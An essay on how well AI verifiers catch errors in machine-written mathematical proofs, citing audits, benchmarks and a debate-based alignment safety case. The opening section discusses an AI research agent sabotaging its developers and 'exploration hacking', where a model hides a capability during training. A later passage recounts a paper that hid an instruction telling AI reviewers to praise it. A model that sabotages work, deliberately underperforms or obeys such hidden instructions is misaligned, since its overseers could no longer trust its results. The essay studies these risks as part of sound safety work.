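A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what such an argument would need for an AI research agent that might sabotage its developers' work. By "honest" they mean that the agent gives correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts as much as a lie. The argument rests on four claims:

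1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by switching to any other policy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because training continues there.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to serious harm.

**Reaching equilibrium.** Steady scores don't show that training has reached equilibrium, because a model might avoid trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. A critic could, for instance, conceal a strong kind of objection by never using it. Their argument has a major gap because it doesn't rule this out, and none of the experiments above looked for it. Kenton and colleagues came closest by prompting models to behave in misaligned ways. Training still raised the models' accuracy, more so with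 a critic. But following a bad prompt is different from hiding a capability. To test for exploration hacking, Buhl and colleagues suggest training Bob further while holding Alice fixed. If her reward barely falls, Bob was probably not holding back strong objections, and Alice was probably not relying on him to do so. Kenton and colleagues' set-up could be adapted for this test.

Being right at equilibrium requires a protocol in which obfuscated arguments lose, conclusions that don't change with small errors in the sub-claims, and judges without systematic biases. The experiments give the most evidence about the judges. Random mistakes should average out over a long training run, but a preference for long texts does not, as MiniMax and Kenton and colleagues both found. None of the experiments tested obfuscation. A proof in which every lemma matters doesn't meet the requirement about small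 errors, although Buhl and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate should then return no answer instead of a false one.

**Staying accurate in use.** Buhl and colleagues propose using debates to check the agent's work throughout its use and retraining the agent on the results. The mathematical systems stopped learning before their final tests, which used competition problems much like those in training. No one has tested how their verifiers' error rates would change on research mathematics.

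The argument covers only uses in which it would take many bad actions to cause serious harm, and it assumes that every error is as harmful as possible. A single wrong proof may do little damage if others check it before relying on it. But if a result depends on 50 theorems, and the proof of each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 39% chance that at least one proof is wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose repeating the debate several times for each of the agent's final research papers and using a paper only if it passes every time.

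## Proof-writing systems in use: which errors are caught and which are missed

Experimenters can compare the verifier's verdict with a known answer on a competition problem, but open problems have no known answer, so someone who knows the field has to read what the verifier accepted. Few teams have done this on a large scale, and in the most complete record, the verifier did poorly.

### How many accepted proofs are right

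In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems listed as open in Thomas Bloom's online database of problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI verifier passed 212 of the answers. Human experts graded those 212 and set 12 aside as ambiguous. Of the other 200, 137 were flawed and 63 (about a third) were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 (6.5% of the 200) answered the intended question.

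The verifier may still have been fairly good. Suppose Gemini wrote one answer to each problem and the verifier passed every correct one. Excluding the 12 ambiguous cases, 625 answers would then be wrong, and the verifier rejected 488 of them, or 78%. Most of the answers it passed were wrong because it had so few correct ones to pass. For 90% of the accepted answers to be correct, it could have passed only seven of the 625 wrong ones.

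Feng and colleagues used the verifier to narrow down what the experts had to read, and it ruled out 488 of the 700 problems. Even the 13 good answers needed more work. Eight of those problems already had solutions in the literature. The other five answers seem to be new, though the team at first counted six and reclassified one as a rediscovery within a week. They conclude that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

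OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an internal model's attempts at all of the first ten FirstProof questions. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the process included exchanges between that model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and researchers sometimes prompted the model to clarify its reasoning. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought that at least five attempts were probably correct. Another attempt, which it had been confident about, turned out to be wrong.

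Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, describe an open-source system with a verifier that has an unusual amount of control. Each round runs as follows:

1. One or more reasoners read the problem and a shared set of notes. Each writes down whatever it can find, such as a proof, a special case or a counterexample.
2. The verifier reads all of this, points out unjustified steps, and decides what goes into the notes. The reasoners can't change the notes themselves.
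3. A third model summarizes the round, and the next round starts from the updated notes.

A run ends after a fixed number of rounds, so a "completed" run may have solved nothing. None of the models can search the web or run code, because the developers wanted to test reasoning alone. The verifier therefore can't look up a cited theorem or test a formula with a program.

Bolzano's first eight successes were on problems that experts had selected, and experts checked every proof. For the larger experiment, a separate AI workflow extracted about 3,800 open problems from papers. Bolzano then worked on them without human help, using one reasoner per round.

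| Source of the problems | Problems | Model and rounds | Promising | Counted as solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent preprints in combinatorics and algorithms | 1,600 | GPT-5.5, 4 rounds | 250 | 90 |
| Papers at STOC 2026, a leading theory conference | 420 | GPT-5.5, 4 rounds | 41 | 4 |
| Earlier papers at STOC and two similar conferences | 900 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2 rounds | 57 | 40 |
| A combinatorics workshop | 880 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2 rounds | 137 | 80 |

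The last column adds up to 214, but it mixes two standards. In three of the rows, the number is an estimate based partly on language models' assessments, though feedback from the papers' authors suggests that it is reasonable. The STOC row counts only four results, which the team checked carefully and the source papers' authors confirmed, though for two of them those authors reviewed only the main idea. The share of promising outputs that count as solved is 47% by the first standard and 10% by the second. The 10% is a minimum, because the team picked four results to send out and does not say that the other 37 failed. The total of about 200 solved problems is still an estimate, and nobody has checked most of those proofs as thoroughly as the four.

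One of the four shows why an explicit construction is convenient evidence. Bolzano produced a polynomial of degree four in two variables, with rational coefficients, that is zero or less at exactly one point, and that point is irrational. The polynomial is strongly convex, which means roughly that its graph is a bowl with a single lowest point. A reader can check the claim without knowing how Bolzano found the polynomial, by confirming that it is strongly convex and that its value and its slope in each variable are zero at that point.

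### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Of the 63 technically correct answers to Erdős problems, 50 did not answer the question as intended. A verifier that only checks whether the steps follow will pass all 50. Showing the verifier the original task in each round helps if the reasoner has changed the statement, but not if the original wording is imprecise.

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) suggests that conjectures are often loosely worded. The team took one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen recent papers and gave them to GPT models in up to three passes, with a stronger model each time. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A new instance of the same model reviewed each proposal, and 84% passed. But many of the counterexamples were objects that the mathematicians who posed the conjectures had probably meant to exclude, such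 as the group with only one element. Another was a graph with a single vertex, which the model described as a "literal counterexample".

Several of these answers also listed changes to the conjecture that would rule out the counterexample. A verifier could routinely ask for the smallest such change and whether the reasoner can still refute the conjecture after making it. If the reasoner can't, it has probably found an oversight in the wording, which is worth telling the authors about but doesn't settle what they wanted to know.

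Some errors start before the reasoner sees the problem, because a conjecture often depends on assumptions in the paper's introduction or on conventions that specialists don't write down. Jenne and colleagues had a model collect the necessary context for each conjecture, but even after they improved its instructions, another model often judged the context insufficient. Zámečník and colleagues deal with this at the end by comparing promising results with the source paper. When they audit a result further, the auditing model treats the extracted problem only as a hint and has to find support for it in the paper.

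*TCSAlgBench* extracted 398 theorems from 138 papers, using detailed rules for restoring missing definitions and assumptions. It developed the rules on 21 examples, then checked 40 more statements by hand and judged all 40 faithful and self-contained. So careful extraction can work, at least for published theorems. Conjectures are probably harder to extract, because authors tend to state their assumptions less fully than those of theorems.

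### Errors that spread

Bolzano's later rounds build on its notes. Zámečník and colleagues warn that if the verifier accepts a false lemma, the lemma may stay in the notes and later models may repeat it with increasing confidence. Extra rounds then do harm by adding work that depends on the mistake.

Errors can spread between papers in the same way. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on its 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. A verifier could have checked every step in one of the dependent papers and still missed the problem if it didn't also check the reference. The Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction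 Watch that he suspects people will find more errors. OpenAI's revisions to fourteen other manuscripts included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer hypotheses.

These withdrawals are weak evidence about whether questioning works, because there is no sign that a separate verifier had questioned the proofs. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The model may well have criticized its own drafts before answering, but Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell. OpenAI did warn readers, in its description of the collection, that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that some results without a Lean version "could have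 issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

The withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This can't serve as an error rate, because hardly anyone could have read much of the collection in a day.

As a partial defence, Jenne and colleagues told the model in the second and third passes to treat earlier attempts as untrusted notes and to verify any claim before relying on it. In one third-pass answer, the model reported that an inequality at the core of the second attempt was false. Of the eleven proofs from the third pass, seven built on the earlier attempts and four took a new approach. All eleven passed review, but this is weak evidence that they are correct, because the reviewer was another copy of the model that wrote them.

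### Questioning a proof or starting again

*TCSAlgBench* compares questioning the same proof ten times with asking for ten new ones when the budget is limited. In each task, the reasoner sees the theorem, the definitions and the earlier work that the source paper cites, but not the source paper. The final proof passes if at least two of three GPT-5.5 instances accept it.

| Reasoner (reasoning effort) | At least one of ten separate proofs accepted | Proof accepted after one ten-round discussion |
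|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (maximum) | 13.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (high) | 14.6% | 9.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (extra high) | 11.3% | 9.5% |

Discussion with a verifier did better for all eight GPT and Claude Opus configurations and worse for both versions of Fable 5. Fable 5 may already check its own work so much that an outside verifier adds little, but nobody has tested this explanation.

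The comparison allows each side ten proofs, but the discussion takes about twenty model calls if the verifier reads every version, while the separate proofs take ten. In another respect the comparison favours the separate proofs, because a flawed proof could pass the final vote on any of ten submissions, and the discussion submits only one.

The two options also work well together. Running five separate discussions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of proved theorems from 18.8% to 23.6% and GPT-5.5's from 11.3% to 18.1%.

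All 398 statements are theorems from accepted papers, so this test mostly measures completeness. It can't show how often the verifier would accept a proof of a false conjecture. One of the developers read ten GPT-5.5 proofs that the verifier had accepted and found them all correct. That is encouraging, but if one in five accepted proofs were wrong, a random sample of ten would still all be correct 11% of the time.

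A second comparison tested different ways of organizing the work, with GPT-5.5 as reasoner, verifier and final grader. The developers then had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the same proofs. With the new grader, the number of theorems counted as proved fell from 84 to 72 for discussion and rose from 93 to 96 for the method in which the reasoner first splits the theorem into explicit intermediate claims.

GPT-5.5 may overlook its own mistakes, and spelling out the intermediate claims may expose them, but the results don't settle either point. A third method, which also split theorems into claims and searched among the possible splits, fell from 96 to 84. Opus may also have been wrong about some of the proofs it rejected, and an expert would have to read the disputed ones to find out.

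### Which errors questioning catches

The evidence varies a great deal from one kind of error to another. Entries in bold mark the places where there is none.

| Error | Does questioning catch it? | Evidence | Does Lean catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula is false at small values | Probably, if the verifier tries those values | Numerical counterexamples helped the judge on some of Arcadia Alignment's coding problems. **None for written proofs** | Yes |
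| A construction is missing | It should, if the verifier asks for the object | **None** | Not always, since Lean accepts existence proofs that construct nothing |
| A step has a gap | Often, but far from always | Sun's step-level verifier rejected all 10 invalid proofs. In the Erdős audit, 137 of 200 graded answers were flawed although they had passed | Yes |
| A citation is wrong | Only if the verifier can read the source | GPT-5 accepted a proof of Cohen's conjecture 17 at once, and a related version misquotes a theorem about primes. **No catch rate for systems that look citations up** | Yes, unless the cited theorem enters as an axiom |
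| The statement has changed, or the reasoner has misread it | Often not | 50 of 63 technically correct Erdős answers missed the intended question | No |
| Both models have the same blind spot | Not by asking the same model again | Opus accepted fewer of the proofs that GPT-5.5 had written, questioned and passed. **No direct evidence** | Yes for a false step, no for a shared misreading |
| Someone has hidden a flaw on purpose | Unknown | A trained verifier became harder to fool on grade-school problems. **None for research proofs** | Yes for a false step, no for a misleading definition |

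**Formulas and small values.** A formula that fails for small values should be the easiest error to catch. The composite-numbers formula, for example, fails at n = 3. But a verifier can pick the wrong values or get the sum wrong, as Arcadia Alignment's critic did, and Bolzano's verifier can't run a program to check.

A valid proof can show that something exists without constructing it. For example, an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives (√2)² = 2, which is rational. Lean will accept this proof, but the proof doesn't establish which case holds. A verifier's request for an explicit pair might produce √2 and log₂ 9, which are both irrational and satisfy √2^(log₂ 9) = 3.

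A missing construction doesn't matter if the task is only to prove existence, but it does when a computer scientist wants an algorithm to use. *TCSAlgBench* replaced named algorithms with existence claims to avoid giving away the construction, but it reports no separate count of proofs that failed because they lacked one.

When a verifier and a reasoner miss the same errors, the usual suggestion is to add a model from another company. Scientific American describes a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that did this on the second batch of FirstProof questions. The system is built on ChatGPT, but when stuck it can consult a "council" that includes Claude and Gemini. It got the best score in the test, six or seven out of ten, ahead of a system that used ChatGPT alone. With only ten questions, the lead could easily be luck. A council also gives the reasoner more computation, which might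 have helped even if all the models miss the same errors. Some runs cost almost $1,000 and ended with a wrong answer.

As far as anyone knows, the reasoners in these proof-writing systems were trying to be right. Someone who wanted to deceive a verifier might hide an instruction in the document rather than a flaw in the mathematics. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with an instruction inside one of its figures, in tiny type the same colour as the graph, that told AI reviewers to review it favourably. A person found it, and the publisher has retracted the paper. A verifier that reads whole documents is exposed to the same trick, so it seems wise to give it only text that a person can also see.

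### What a proof checker adds

A proof checker catches the largest group of errors in the Erdős audit, the 137 flawed answers. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* gives an AI system credit only if it proves or disproves a conjecture in Lean. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 that were still open in his database. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). This result can't be compared directly with the 212 acceptances in the earlier audit, since Bloom picked these problems partly for their difficulty. Unlike in the audit, no expert had to read through wrong proofs to find the right ones.

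But someone has to write the statement in Lean first. *TCSAlgBench* describes an attempt to automate this step. The Lean statement must compile. A model that hasn't seen the original then translates it back into prose, and two other models must agree that the prose matches the original. They also check that the statement isn't trivially true. Only 221 of the 398 theorems passed (56%). The resulting Lean statements have no proofs, and *TCSAlgBench* still calls them provisional. Many parts of research mathematics lack the definitions that such statements need, so for now a verifier that reads prose is often the only option.

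When the reasoner writes the formal version itself, a misreading of the problem can go undetected. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the model behind OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 also converted every proof into Lean. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements in OpenAI's October release matched the original problems.

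A Lean certificate also covers only the formal proof, not the prose beside it. If the two use different arguments, as they may for Cohen's conjecture 41, the theorem can be true while the published explanation is wrong. Mathematicians read proofs partly to find methods and lemmas to reuse, and they will take these from the prose. A verifier can help by asking, for each lemma in the prose, which part of the Lean file proves it.

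A proof checker also doesn't check whether a result has already been published. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification would not have corrected the misread statements of the Erdős problems or found the earlier solutions. They also worry about "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying its source.

It is probably best to check the statement first, because formalizing a long proof takes a lot of work, and in the Erdős audit that work would have been wasted on four in five of the technically correct answers. A verifier can then look for obvious gaps in the prose, and Lean can check the remaining steps.

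### What the records leave out

Most of these records have no comparison group. Zámečník and colleagues say they did not compare Bolzano with direct use of the same models, so the verifier may have contributed a lot or almost nothing to its 214 solutions. Their four collections differ in model, number of rounds and type of problem, so comparing them doesn't isolate the verifier's effect either. *TCSAlgBench* does have a comparison group, but its final grader is a language model.

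The published successes are also selected from a larger set of attempts. OpenAI's 372 problems were about 9% of the roughly 4,000 it had given the model. Leech and colleagues contrast this with a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. Someone who saw only the solved problems could not have told these rates apart. Jenne and colleagues avoided this selection by drawing their conjectures at random, but they had no experts to check the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided it by using a fixed list, but their list is of hard problems and covers only proofs in Lean.

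Much less is known about the proofs that verifiers reject. Zámečník and colleagues did not systematically review the roughly 3,300 outputs that Bolzano left unflagged, and they acknowledge that some may contain useful results. The experts in the Erdős audit graded only answers that had passed, so we can't tell from their figures how many correct answers the verifier rejected. An overly strict verifier and a weak reasoner both produce a long list of unsolved problems, so we can't tell from the list alone which is responsible.

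The records count only the errors that survived questioning. Showing that a verifier catches gaps requires knowing how many gaps were in the first draft and which of them the verifier pointed out. The developers presumably already have the logs needed to find out. They could draw fifty first drafts at random, have experts mark the errors without seeing the verifier's objections, and then check which errors the verifier named and which remain in the final version.
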